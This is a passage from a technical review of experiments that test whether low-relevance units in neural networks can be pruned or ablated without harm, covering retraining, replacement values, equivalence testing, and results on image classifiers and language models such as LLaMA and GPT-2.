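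Retraining makes the test even more lenient. The remaining weights adjust to make up for what is missing, so the final accuracy depends on what the network was able to relearn. Asiaee compared five ways of choosing units in DeiT-Tiny with random choice, then trained each pruned network for ten more passes through the data. All of them finished within 0.7 points of the original accuracy of 84.62 per cent. The best result, 85.30 per cent, came from removing three quarters of the units at random. One method, which replaced each removed unit with a weighted sum of kept ones, had left the network at between 2.6 and 4.4 per cent before retraining, but that network also recovered completely. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking of the methods means little, but retraining clearly erased a difference of about 80 points. Yeom and colleagues ran their experiments with and without fine-tuning,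 and LRP clearly beat the older pruning criteria only without it.

### The case for retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deliberately included retraining in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), their test of methods that score the pixels of an image. At the time, experimenters commonly blanked out the highest-scoring pixels and checked how much worse the network did. But a photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone.

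ROAR therefore replaced the highest-scored pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. When 90 per cent of pixels were chosen at random and replaced, a network trained on ordinary images was right 0.5 per cent of the time, while networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent on intact images. The altered images still held enough information for a new network to do quite well, so most of the original network's loss of accuracy must have come from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

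Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial problem with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which placed the useless features first. When they removed features without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the useless features appear important. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all twelve useless features, 75 per cent of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

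They acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one whose scores are being tested. The new network may use pixels that the old one ignored. It may also get the same information from other pixels, in which case accuracy will not drop until all copies of that information are removed. The problem is worse for neurons. A pixel refers to the same part of the image in both networks, but training from scratch produces different neurons, while fine-tuning changes what the existing neurons do.

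Eswar and colleagues reply that a pruning test can also account for the shock of removal by measuring the gap between the two curves. Both curves come from zeroing equal numbers of rows in the same network, so any shock from zeroing itself should affect both and cancel in the gap. They add that random removal produces a gap close to zero or negative, so zeroing alone does not create a positive one.

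This works only in part. The shock cancels only if it is the same whichever rows one removes, but zeroing a row with large outputs disturbs the network more than zeroing one with outputs near zero. The results of the random control also did not fit this argument neatly. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, its gap was −116,854, the difference between two perplexities that were each above 600,000. The gap is small relative to those perplexities, but its size is more than a thousand times the perplexity of 98 that integrated gradients achieved.

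The shock matters less for the question of near-zero effects, because it mostly pushes the result toward a larger change in output. If removing the low-scored units barely changes the output, the loss of information and the shock must both have been small, unless they happened to offset each other. A pass is therefore fairly reliable, but a failure is harder to interpret, since the units may have mattered or the network may have been unable to handle the replacement values.

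### What replaces a removed activation

Where the replacement value is inserted can change the result. An attention layer puts its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies the whole row by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice before the mixing removes that head. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution. On the word-repetition task, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the versions shared none of their five most important heads.

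Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation. The main alternatives are the unit's average and its value on another input. (An experimenter can also shrink the activation only part of the way, which treats ablation as a dose.)

This choice can determine whether a neuron appears to have a large effect or none. For example, an output might be y = p + q, where neuron *p* has an activation of 5 on every input and neuron *q* has an activation of 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the rest. The table gives the average absolute change in y when each neuron is ablated on its own.

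| Replacement value | *p* (always 5) | *q* (4 or 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 5 |
| The neuron's average | 0 | 1 |
| Its value on a random input | 0 | 1 |

Under zero ablation, *p* looks as important as *q*. Under mean ablation it does nothing, because 5 replaces 5. Both results are correct. The activation of *p* carries no information about the input, but the output still depends on having that 5 added to it. Asiaee proves that one can always delete such a neuron without loss by moving its contribution into the next layer's bias, a fixed number that each neuron adds to its sum:

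new bias = old bias + constant × outgoing weight.

Here the weight is 1, so adding 5 to the bias makes *p* unnecessary. Mean ablation better tests whether a neuron passes on anything that varies with the input, while zero ablation better tests whether one can delete the neuron without adjusting the rest of the network.

In trained networks, the replacement value does not always change the conclusion. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical patterns in seven language models. Setting these units to zero reduced performance by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for the same number of random units. Replacing activations with averages also reduced performance more for the chosen units than for random ones. *Compressed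 Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance dropped by a similar amount with either replacement, 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with averages, compared with about 6 per cent for five random heads.

A score predicts the effect of one particular replacement, so the test should use the same one. Attribution patching towards the average gives *p* a score of 0, so if an experimenter then prunes by zeroing, *p* will be a false negative because the replacements differ, not because the attribution method failed. Mishra used mismatched replacements like these, scoring heads by mean ablation and pruning them by setting weights to zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that the choice of replacement can change which methods look best. Gradient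 methods that did well when the replacement came from another input did much worse with zeros. With zeros, a version of LRP for transformers did much better than expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that every common replacement does two kinds of damage. It deletes what the activation conveyed about the input, which is the loss an experimenter wants to measure. But it may also insert a false signal, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or end up with a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To keep it as small as possible, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

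a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the unit set to a, normal output),

where L is a measure of how far apart the two outputs are.

The best constant may differ from the average. Suppose *q* is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and feeds into max(0, *q* − 5), which is 0 when *q* is 4 and 1 when *q* is 6. Setting *q* to zero or to its average of 5 always gives 0, so the average squared error is 0.5. Using the value of *q* from a random input also gives an average squared error of 0.5, since the result is wrong by 1 half of the time. Setting *q* to 5.5 always gives 0.5, which reduces the average squared error to 0.25.

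Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than a*. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants. The damage from a random draw is the average of the damage from each constant, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant, a*. In practice there is no formula for a*, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the unit's average and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

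The value used to replace a component's output can greatly change the measured damage. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, one at a time, on indirect object identification. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero, 33.0 per cent as much as the average, and 17.7 per cent as much as a value from a random input. By this measure, zero ablation overstated the importance of a typical component about ninefold. A low-scored unit that fails a test with zeros might therefore pass one with better constants.

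But optimal ablation also makes the test easier to pass. One can move a constant into the next layer's bias, so fitting the best constants for a set of neurons amounts to retraining those biases, which is a small amount of the retraining that spoils a test. Li and Janson accept this because they want to know the best performance the network could have had without the component. Someone testing whether the network as it stands depends on a unit may prefer the average, which isn't fitted to the output. Optimal ablation also takes more work when many units are removed at once, since the best constant for each depends on which others are missing.

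### Which output to score and which to measure

A relevance score measures relevance to a particular output, and choosing the wrong output can ruin a pruning test. Mishra studied two 1.5-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Mishra scored each head by how much ablating it raised the loss, either on the tokens of the final answer or on the tokens of the reasoning, and then removed the lowest-scored heads, 40 of 336 in one model and 44 of 336 in the other. Scoring on the final answer led to lower GSM8K accuracy than scoring on the reasoning, by 27.6 points in one model and 32.2 in the other. Accuracy was lower in all five runs on both models.

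Mishra attributes the result to a form of saturation. The model has usually stated its final answer earlier in its reasoning, so it only has to copy that answer. The loss on the final-answer tokens was below 0.001 in both models, and ablating most heads hardly changed it. In one model, a single head had 97 per cent of the total score, so the ranking of the other 335 was nearly arbitrary.

Saturation cannot fully explain these losses, however. In the model that lost 32.2 points, the top head held only 26 per cent of the total. Mishra also scored the heads on final answers with the reasoning deleted from the text, which made the answers hard to predict and so removed the saturation. Pruning by those scores was just as bad, with losses of 27.6 and 35.9 points. A simpler explanation is that the pruned model has to write its own reasoning during the test, and scores for the final answer, saturated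 or not, do not identify the heads it needs to do so.

The measure of damage can also be misleading. As with the entropy neurons, accuracy misses changes that leave the top prediction the same. On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 Small was right 99.5 per cent of the time, and ablating a head could make the model considerably less confident without changing that figure. On an arithmetic task, the same model got everything wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer could still rise or fall on both tasks. Using accuracy therefore biases a test of near-zero effects towards finding them, because an insensitive measure misses real effects.

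Perplexity is a finer measure than accuracy but can miss what matters to a user. Mishra reports that, in one 7-billion-parameter model, pruning by final-answer scores gave accuracy 20.5 points lower than pruning by reasoning scores, but also gave a loss on reasoning text 0.35 lower, which would suggest a better model. One possible reason is that the loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a correct solution, while a model that writes its own solution can be thrown off by one early mistake. The evidence for a disagreement is weak, because it comes from three runs and the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy difference, −7.4 to 38.4 points, includes zero. In the other 7-billion-parameter model, both measures slightly favoured the final-answer scores. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model for which Mishra gives the figure, loss rose by 3.18 as accuracy collapsed, so perplexity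 would have shown the damage there.

### Damage that averages hide

Every measure so far is an average over examples, which can stay the same even when results for some examples get worse. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68 to 75.87 per cent, but in 170 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90 per cent of weights removed, average accuracy was 72.60 per cent and there were 637 such classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

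Hooker and colleagues also collected the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81 per cent of them correctly, against 76.75 per cent of all test images. People who examined a sample judged that 44 per cent required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of other images. Pruning did the most harm to the less frequent and more difficult cases.

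Part of this is noise. A test at the 5 per cent level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, and storing the weights at lower precision, which left accuracy at 76.65 per cent, flagged 58. Lower precision also changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, nearly as many as the 2,193 that changed when half the weights were pruned. At moderate levels of pruning, the results for classes are therefore more convincing than those for single images, but at 90 per cent, with 5,136 changed images, both are well above the noise. Hooker and colleagues also pruned small weights gradually during training, so their results concern averages as a measure of damage, not relevance scores. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) later traced the uneven damage to differences between groups in the slope and curvature of the loss, the same quantities that early pruning methods averaged over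 all the training data.

Relevance scores are also averages, so they can miss the same rare effects as the pruning test that is meant to check them. A neuron that changes the output by 5 on one input in a thousand, and has no effect on the rest, has an average effect of 0.005. It will probably get a low score, because a set of 128 reference samples has only about a 12 per cent chance of including any input on which it acts. Removing it will then barely change average performance, so the test result will agree with the score. An experimenter can guard against this by reporting the damage for separate groups of inputs, or for the worst-affected examples, alongside the average.

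## What have the tests found when low-relevance neurons are removed?

Researchers have removed large shares of the low-scored units from image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, especially when the network had only a few classes to tell apart. In language models, attribution is far better than chance at identifying dispensable weight rows, but removing just 5 per cent of the rows has usually raised perplexity noticeably.

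### Small networks with neurons to spare

Yeom and colleagues began with small networks that classified points on a plane. Each network had two inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They removed the 1,000 lowest-scored of the 3,000 neurons at once, without retraining, and repeated this 50 times with different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. LRP and the two gradient scores used five reference samples per class, while weight size needs none.

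| Task | Intact | LRP | Activation × gradient | Gradient alone | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (2 classes) | 99.90 | 99.86 | 84.70 | 86.07 | 99.60 |
| Circles (2 classes) | 100.00 | 99.89 | 87.18 | 82.23 | 97.10 |
| Four classes | 94.95 | 91.85 | 77.34 | 67.96 | 91.00 |

On the two-class tasks, removing the neurons that LRP rates least relevant has almost no joint effect measurable by accuracy. On the four-class task, LRP does better than all the other methods tested, but the network's error rate still rises by about three fifths, from 5.05 to 8.15 per cent. The result also depends on having enough reference samples. With one per class instead of five, accuracy after LRP pruning fell to 85, 70 and 63 per cent on the three tasks.

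There was no control in which neurons were removed at random. The poor results of the two gradient scores partly make up for this, because they show that removing some sets of 1,000 neurons harms the network. But weight size, which does not depend on the data, did nearly as well as LRP on two of the three tasks, and the neurons it ranked lowest were mostly different. Networks this large for their task may have many sets of 1,000 neurons that can be removed without harm.

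Yeom and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on points with a lot of added noise. On the moons task, pruning by weight size then gave higher accuracy than pruning by LRP, but the LRP-pruned network behaved more like the intact one. Although its lower accuracy makes it a worse classifier, the LRP-pruned network better supports the claim that the removed neurons had near-zero effect, because a gain in accuracy would also be an effect of removing them.

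### Image classifiers that retrain after each cut

The larger experiments used standard convolutional networks, including VGG-16, with 4,224 filters, and ResNet-50, with 26,560. Yeom and colleagues took versions pretrained on ImageNet, adapted them to five smaller image datasets, and removed 5 per cent of the filters at a time, retraining after each removal. The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, for the intact network, the network pruned using LRP, and the networks pruned using the three other scores, given as a range.

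| Images (filters removed) | VGG-16 intact | VGG-16, LRP | VGG-16, others | ResNet-50 intact | ResNet-50, LRP | ResNet-50, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (55%) | 88.59 | 83.99 | 82.07–83.00 | 88.28 | 85.38 | 78.71–80.26 |
| Sports events (55%) | 95.95 | 93.29 | 90.19–91.79 | 96.17 | 94.22 | 86.38–88.27 |
| Cats and dogs (60%) | 99.36 | 98.24 | 97.19–97.90 | 98.42 | 98.03 | 93.13–97.02 |
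| Flowers (70%) | 82.26 | 74.59 | 70.53–72.11 | 77.82 | 76.83 | 51.88–58.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (30%) | 91.04 | 93.42 | 93.05–93.36 | 93.55 | 93.23 | 92.76–93.37 |

LRP gives the best result in nine of the ten comparisons. In the most striking one, ResNet-50 on flowers lost one point after 70 per cent of its filters were removed using LRP, compared with between 19 and 26 points using the other criteria.

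On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, all four pruned versions of VGG-16 finished within 0.4 points of one another after retraining, and about two points above the intact network. Yeom and colleagues suggest that pruning may have removed filters for ImageNet classes that the new task doesn't need, but the extra training could also explain the improvement. The choice of score doesn't explain it, since pruning with each score produced it.

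Retraining closed the gap less on flowers than on CIFAR-10 because it had about 2,000 training images instead of 50,000 and had to make up for the loss of more than twice the share of filters. The gap also depends on the network. With the same images and the same share of filters removed, the four scores ended up only 4 points apart in VGG-16 but 25 points apart in ResNet-50.

These figures include the effect of retraining, so none of them measures the effect of removal alone. LRP's lead on ResNet-50 is good evidence that the filters it kept were more useful than those the other methods kept, but the one-point loss after retraining could have been much larger before it.

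### The same networks without retraining

Yeom and colleagues also ran experiments without retraining the network after pruning. In one, they took networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, kept only the outputs needed to tell cats from dogs, and scored the filters on ten pictures of each. With LRP, accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent as more filters were removed, while accuracy with the other scoring methods was much lower.

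This is a strong result for a narrow task. Most of what an ImageNet network can recognise doesn't help it tell cats from dogs, so a filter that matters for recognising bicycles can have no effect on this task but a large effect on others. When Yeom and colleagues built harder two-way tasks by pairing image collections of aircraft, birds and cars, they could remove fewer filters from ResNet-50 before accuracy fell, although they could still remove the largest share with LRP.

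In two of the 20 runs with VGG-16, accuracy changed abruptly after about half of the filters had been removed, then quickly recovered as more were removed. Yeom and colleagues investigated but found no explanation. The network was not retrained, so the later removals must have offset the earlier damage. Removing a set of filters can therefore have a large effect even when removing a bigger set that contains it has a small one.

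Another experiment used only three randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In the convolutional layers, LRP led activation times gradient by up to 9.6 points in VGG-16, 61.8 in ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and 51.8 in ResNet-50. In VGG-16's fully connected layers, the pruning rate made no significant difference to accuracy with any of the scores. Those layers satisfy the joint claim for this task, but this is weak evidence for any of the scores because every ranking passed.

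### Vision transformers and attention heads

Hatefi and colleagues extended the test to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model has 46,080 neurons in its linear layers and 144 attention heads. For each method, they recorded the largest share of units they could remove without retraining while keeping at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy. The figures below are these shares, in per cent, for tasks with three ImageNet classes, averaged over 20 random seeds, with a margin of about 3 points.

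| Units removed | Tuned LRP | Earlier LRP rule | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 26 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18 filters | 41 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Vision transformer neurons | 57 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| Vision transformer heads | 66 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

For filters and neurons, LRP allows much more pruning than random choice. For attention heads, random choice does surprisingly well because nearly half of them can be removed, whichever ones they are. Passing the test with 40 per cent of heads removed is therefore no evidence for a ranking's scores. Integrated gradients did worse than random choice on heads, and in VGG-16 it was no better than random within the margin of error.

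The 95 per cent rule is a lenient standard for a near-zero effect. A network whose accuracy falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent still passes, although it makes 45 per cent more mistakes.

Tuning also complicates the comparison. Hatefi and colleagues searched for the LRP settings that kept accuracy highest over the whole range of pruning rates. This makes sense for compressing a network, but it means the score was chosen partly because it does well on the test. Without that search, a simple LRP rule applied throughout the vision transformer still reached 49 per cent for neurons and 64 per cent for heads, so most of the advantage does not depend on tuning. Another set of rules, which other researchers had designed to explain the transformer's decisions in terms of pixels, reached only 51 per cent for heads, so scores that explain inputs well do not necessarily predict the effects of removing internal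 units.

Much less could be removed when the networks had to recognise all 1,000 classes. In ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16, accuracy fell once more than a couple of per cent of the filters were removed. The vision transformer lost up to 20 per cent of its neurons (about 9,200), or 20 per cent of its heads (about 29), without a meaningful fall in accuracy. This is the best evidence from image classifiers that removing many low-relevance components together has little effect on the full task. Hatefi and colleagues conclude that most of what the convolutional networks learned is relevant to ImageNet, but their results would look the same if most filters had slight effects that added up.

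Besides accuracy, they examined heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision. In one picture, a cat sits beside a corgi and counts slightly against the answer "corgi". As they removed low-scored heads, the cat faded from the heatmap before the corgi's features did. The removed heads therefore contributed to the network's processing, but not in a way the corgi task needed. Across many images, the change in the heatmaps had a correlation of 0.99 with the network's loss of confidence.

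### From single weights to whole rows in language models

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used LRP to prune single weights from language models in the Llama and OPT families. They report a substantial reduction in size with minimal loss of performance. Single weights are the easiest case for pruning because the useless ones can be removed individually, while removing a whole row in a large model discards thousands of weights, including any useful ones. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that whole neurons with low scores can be removed with as little loss.

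Eswar and colleagues tested the harder case, zeroing whole rows in five models. They compared seven rankings: LRP, integrated gradients, a consensus of the two, random order and three simpler scores. The simpler scores were mean activation (the average size of a row's output), weight size, and Wanda, which combines the size of a row's weights with the size of its inputs. The table compares perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after removing the lowest-ranked rows.

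| Model | Intact | LRP, 5% removed | Integrated gradients, 5% | LRP, 30% | Integrated gradients, 30% | Consensus, 30% | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 288 | 603 | 149 | 548,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 599 | 993 | 120 | 102,000 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 71.3 | 13.3 | 830 | 98 | 66 | 762,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 19.6 | 22.3 | 724 | 229 | 187 | 7.2 million |
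| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 26.1 | 45.1 | 514 | 135 | 141 | 3.2 billion |

Attribution methods identify removable neurons far better than mean activation does. In LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 per cent removed, selection by mean activation led to a perplexity of 139,874, more than a thousand times the figure for integrated gradients. Removing the highest-ranked rows first confirms that the scores carry information. Zeroing the 5 per cent of rows that integrated gradients ranked highest raised perplexity to 653,000, compared with 13.3 for the lowest 5 per cent.

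But the methods compared with integrated gradients did very badly. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that treated every token as equally likely would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Random removal and mean activation both left the model with a higher perplexity than that. Removing the lowest 30 per cent of rows by integrated gradients still had a large effect, raising perplexity from about 11 to about 98. This is equivalent to the model's uncertainty growing from 11 equally likely tokens to 98.

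Even at 5 per cent pruning, most of the increases in perplexity are noticeable. The smallest is LRP's on Qwen3-8B, from 18.6 to 19.6, which raises the average loss by about 0.05, or 2 per cent. This is arguably near zero, given that about 62,000 rows were removed. LRP also produced the largest increase, failing badly on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, where perplexity rose nearly sevenfold.

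Task accuracy followed a similar pattern. Eswar and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 67.1 per cent. With 10 per cent of its rows removed, it scored 58.4 with integrated gradients, 32.5 with LRP and 31.3 with random removal. The last two scores are both roughly at the level of guessing, even though perplexity was 219 with LRP and about 40,000 with random removal. With 30 per cent of rows removed, LRP scored 29.2, slightly below random removal at 31.6, and integrated gradients scored 38.3.

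Guessing helps little on LAMBADA, one of the eight tasks, which asks for the last word of a passage. The intact model got 76.6 per cent right. Removing 10 per cent of rows reduced accuracy to 58.6 per cent when the rows were selected using integrated gradients, 8.6 per cent using LRP and zero at random. With 30 per cent removed using integrated gradients, accuracy fell to 5.6 per cent.

The reference samples may have made integrated gradients look somewhat better than it is, since both the scores and the perplexities came from Wikipedia text. When Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on general web text instead, perplexity at 30 per cent pruning rose from 98 to 206 for integrated gradients and fell slightly, from 830 to 732, for LRP.

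### Many small effects or a few large ones?

Removing many low-scored rows together can clearly raise the loss even if each row matters little on its own. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the 5 per cent of rows with the lowest integrated-gradients scores, about 69,000 rows, raises the average loss by 0.23. If the effects of the rows added up, each would raise the loss by only about 0.000003. The claim that low-relevance units have near-zero effect would then be true of every removed row individually but false of the rows as a group.

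Eswar and colleagues provide some evidence from LLaMA-3.2-1B. They appear to have divided the roughly 113,000 rows in each ranking's lowest 30 per cent into about 30 groups, and they called a group dangerous if removing it pushed perplexity above 33, twice the intact model's level. Integrated gradients had no dangerous groups, LRP had one containing 1 per cent of the rows, and mean activation had four that together contained 35 per cent.

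Yet removing all of the integrated-gradients groups together raised perplexity to 603, about 37 times the intact level. If the damage were spread evenly over 30 groups, each would need to multiply perplexity by only 1.13 to produce this increase. An accumulation of modest effects could therefore explain the result, even if the ranking overlooked no crucial rows. The ranking may still have overlooked a few, because a group could nearly double perplexity without reaching the threshold for being counted as dangerous.

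Results from random removal suggest that some rows have very large effects. Eswar and colleagues averaged three random draws for each of the two removal orders. Order means nothing in a random ranking, so the two averages should be similar, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B with 5 per cent of rows removed they were 5,647 and 101. The most likely reason is that removing a few particular rows does enormous damage, and some draws happened to include them. If so, the attribution methods succeed in keeping those rows out of the bottom of the ranking.

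Mean activation does not do this, although its ranking is almost perfectly reproducible. When Eswar and colleagues scored LLaMA-3.1-8B on 8 samples and again on 128, the two mean-activation rankings had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP. A row's typical output is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how strongly later layers respond to that output. In this model, the mean-activation ranking was somewhat negatively correlated with those of the attribution methods.

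### Results that look like a near-zero effect

Mean activation nevertheless produced one of the clearest passes in the study. When Eswar and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of rows with the lowest mean activation from Gemma-3-12B, perplexity stayed at 19.0 and average accuracy at 69.2 per cent. Wanda did equally well. Removing the same share by attribution score raised perplexity to 36.3 for LRP and 57.1 for integrated gradients. Both simple scores failed at 15 per cent, where perplexity rose to 680 for mean activation and about 15,000 for Wanda.

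These rows may have been inactive. Gemma 3 also accepts images, which it processes in a separate encoder that is not used when the input is text. Eswar and colleagues list 499 layers in 38 blocks for this model, but their other four models have exactly seven layers per block, which would give Gemma 3 only 266. The extra layers may well belong to the image encoder. If so, the test was easy, because zeroing a row that already outputs zero changes nothing, and it is more surprising that neither attribution method ranked those rows lowest.

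LRP's weakness on LLaMA-3.1-8B is not fully explained either. Removing the rows it selected did more damage than removing layer-matched random rows, both in that model and in Qwen3-8B, where perplexity was 724 with LRP's selection and 649 with the random one. Integrated gradients easily beat its own layer-matched control in both models. Eswar and colleagues give no reason for the difference. One possible reason is the removal order, since a ranking that starts with the lowest scores instead of those closest to zero removes rows with strongly negative relevance first.

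Eswar and colleagues also combined the two methods, removing only the rows that were in the lowest 30 per cent of both rankings. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 10.7 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 18.6 to 20.9 in Qwen3-8B. They do not say how many rows they removed, but it must be less than 30 per cent, because the two rankings disagree about many rows. Their overlap figures imply about 20 per cent in LLaMA-3.1-8B, or some 270,000 rows. If that estimate is right, this is by far the best support for the joint claim in any language model they tested.

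The intersection result is hard to reconcile with the consensus result, however. The consensus ranking averages a row's positions in the two rankings, and the overlap figures imply that its lowest 5 per cent of rows are all in the lowest 20 per cent of both, so the intersection must include them. Removing those rows alone raised perplexity to 12.6, so removing them along with three times as many others would have had to bring it back down to 10.7. Later removals can offset earlier ones, as the VGG-16 runs showed, but such an exact recovery would be a remarkable coincidence. It seems more likely that the experiment removed fewer rows than the definition of the intersection implies.

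Eswar and colleagues also removed the rows that were in LRP's lowest 30 per cent but not in that of integrated gradients. Perplexity was 28, compared with 66 for the consensus ranking, and they took this as a sign that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than those on which they agree. But if the two rankings share about 20 per cent of all rows, this set contains only about 10 per cent. Removing 10 per cent of rows by the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 16.2, so at equal size the consensus ranking did less damage.

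## How small must an effect be to count as near zero?

Removing the lowest-scored units from a language model usually changed its output at least a little. Whether this counts against the scores depends on how large a change one is willing to ignore. Measured effects are almost never exactly zero (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*), so an experimenter has to choose a nonzero threshold and show that the effect is below it.

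### Failing to detect an effect

In the usual statistical test, a result is non-significant if the data would not be surprising were there no effect. This can happen because the effect is tiny or because the measurements are too noisy to reveal a large one. According to Halsey, about half of scientific papers wrongly report non-significant results as evidence of no effect.

Mishra avoided this mistake. In one 7-billion-parameter model, pruning heads by their scores on reasoning gave accuracy 1.1 points lower than pruning them by their scores on the final answer, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 21.2. Because that interval includes both zero and large differences in either direction, Mishra called the result unresolved.

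*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for showing that an effect is negligible. The experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter, θ, and must then reject two hypotheses, that the effect is θ or more and that it is −θ or less. Rejecting both at the usual 5 per cent level is the same as finding that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −θ and θ.

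With enough data, an ordinary test can detect effects far too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models with more than 11,000 paired trials, used equivalence testing for this reason.

### A bound on missed effects

Kramár and colleagues use similar reasoning to check the units that attribution patching ranks low. Their null hypothesis for each unit n is

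|I(n)| ≥ θ,

where I(n) is the average effect of patching that unit alone. The test therefore presumes that the ranking has missed a large effect until the data show otherwise. To avoid patching the units one at a time, they patch many together:

1. Set aside the top-ranked units (1,024 in their example), which one can check individually.
2. Pick a random subset of the rest, giving each unit a small chance p of inclusion, such as 1 or 3 per cent. Patch the whole subset and record the change in loss. Repeat this many times.
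3. For each unit, take the average change in the runs that included it and subtract the average in the runs that did not. The difference, D, estimates I(n).
4. Apply Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that their data are equally spread out. Its statistic is t = (θ − |D|) / SE, where SE is the standard error of D.
5. Find the lowest θ that the data reject for every unit. This is an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking has missed.

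Suppose there are 10,000 runs and p is 1 per cent, so each neuron is in about 100 of the subsets. For one neuron, the loss rises by 0.052 on average when the subset includes it and by 0.050 when it doesn't, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then D is 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.002. An ordinary test would not detect an effect, but the reversed test, at 99 per cent confidence, would rule out only effects above about 0.007. With a hundred times as many runs and the same averages, the ordinary test would clearly detect an effect, and the reversed test would show that it was below 0.0025.

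The overall bound is the largest of the individual units' bounds. It needs no further correction for the number of units, because if some unit had an effect of θ or more, the overall bound could fall below θ only if that unit's own test was wrong. But the bound still tends to grow with the number of units. Among a million neurons with no effect, the largest D arising by chance would be about five standard errors, which would raise the bound in the example from 0.007 to about 0.015.

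Kramár and colleagues tried this on a single pair of prompts, and the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. When they averaged over many pairs, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs.

Such a bound doesn't show whether the remaining effects are small enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes similar bounds from its data and calls them exclusion bounds, because nobody chose them in advance as the smallest effects that matter. One bound was so wide that the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

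### When effects do not add

Comparing runs with and without a unit isolates its effect only if the effects of patched units roughly add up. To see what happens otherwise, Kramár and colleagues consider a model in which pairs of units interact. The interaction of two units is their joint effect minus the sum of their single-unit effects. On average, the estimate is then

D = I(n) + p × (sum of n's interactions with the other units).

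Redundancy creates such interactions. Suppose patching either of two redundant neurons does nothing, but patching both raises the loss by 1. Their interaction is then 1, so with p at 1 per cent, D averages 0.01 for each. This is close to the single-unit effect of 0 but reflects almost none of the joint effect, because both neurons are in the same subset only about once in 10,000 runs.

The error is safe here because it makes the effect look larger than it is, but in other cases it can hide an effect. For example, if patching a neuron lowers the loss by 0.02 and the neuron's interactions add up to 2, D averages zero.

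*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured a strong interaction of this kind in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Ablating a group of heads together with their backups reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 1.30, while the eleven single-head effects added up to only 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum of the single-head effects. A check on random sets could therefore miss interactions among the heads that matter most to the task.

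### Below the measurement floor

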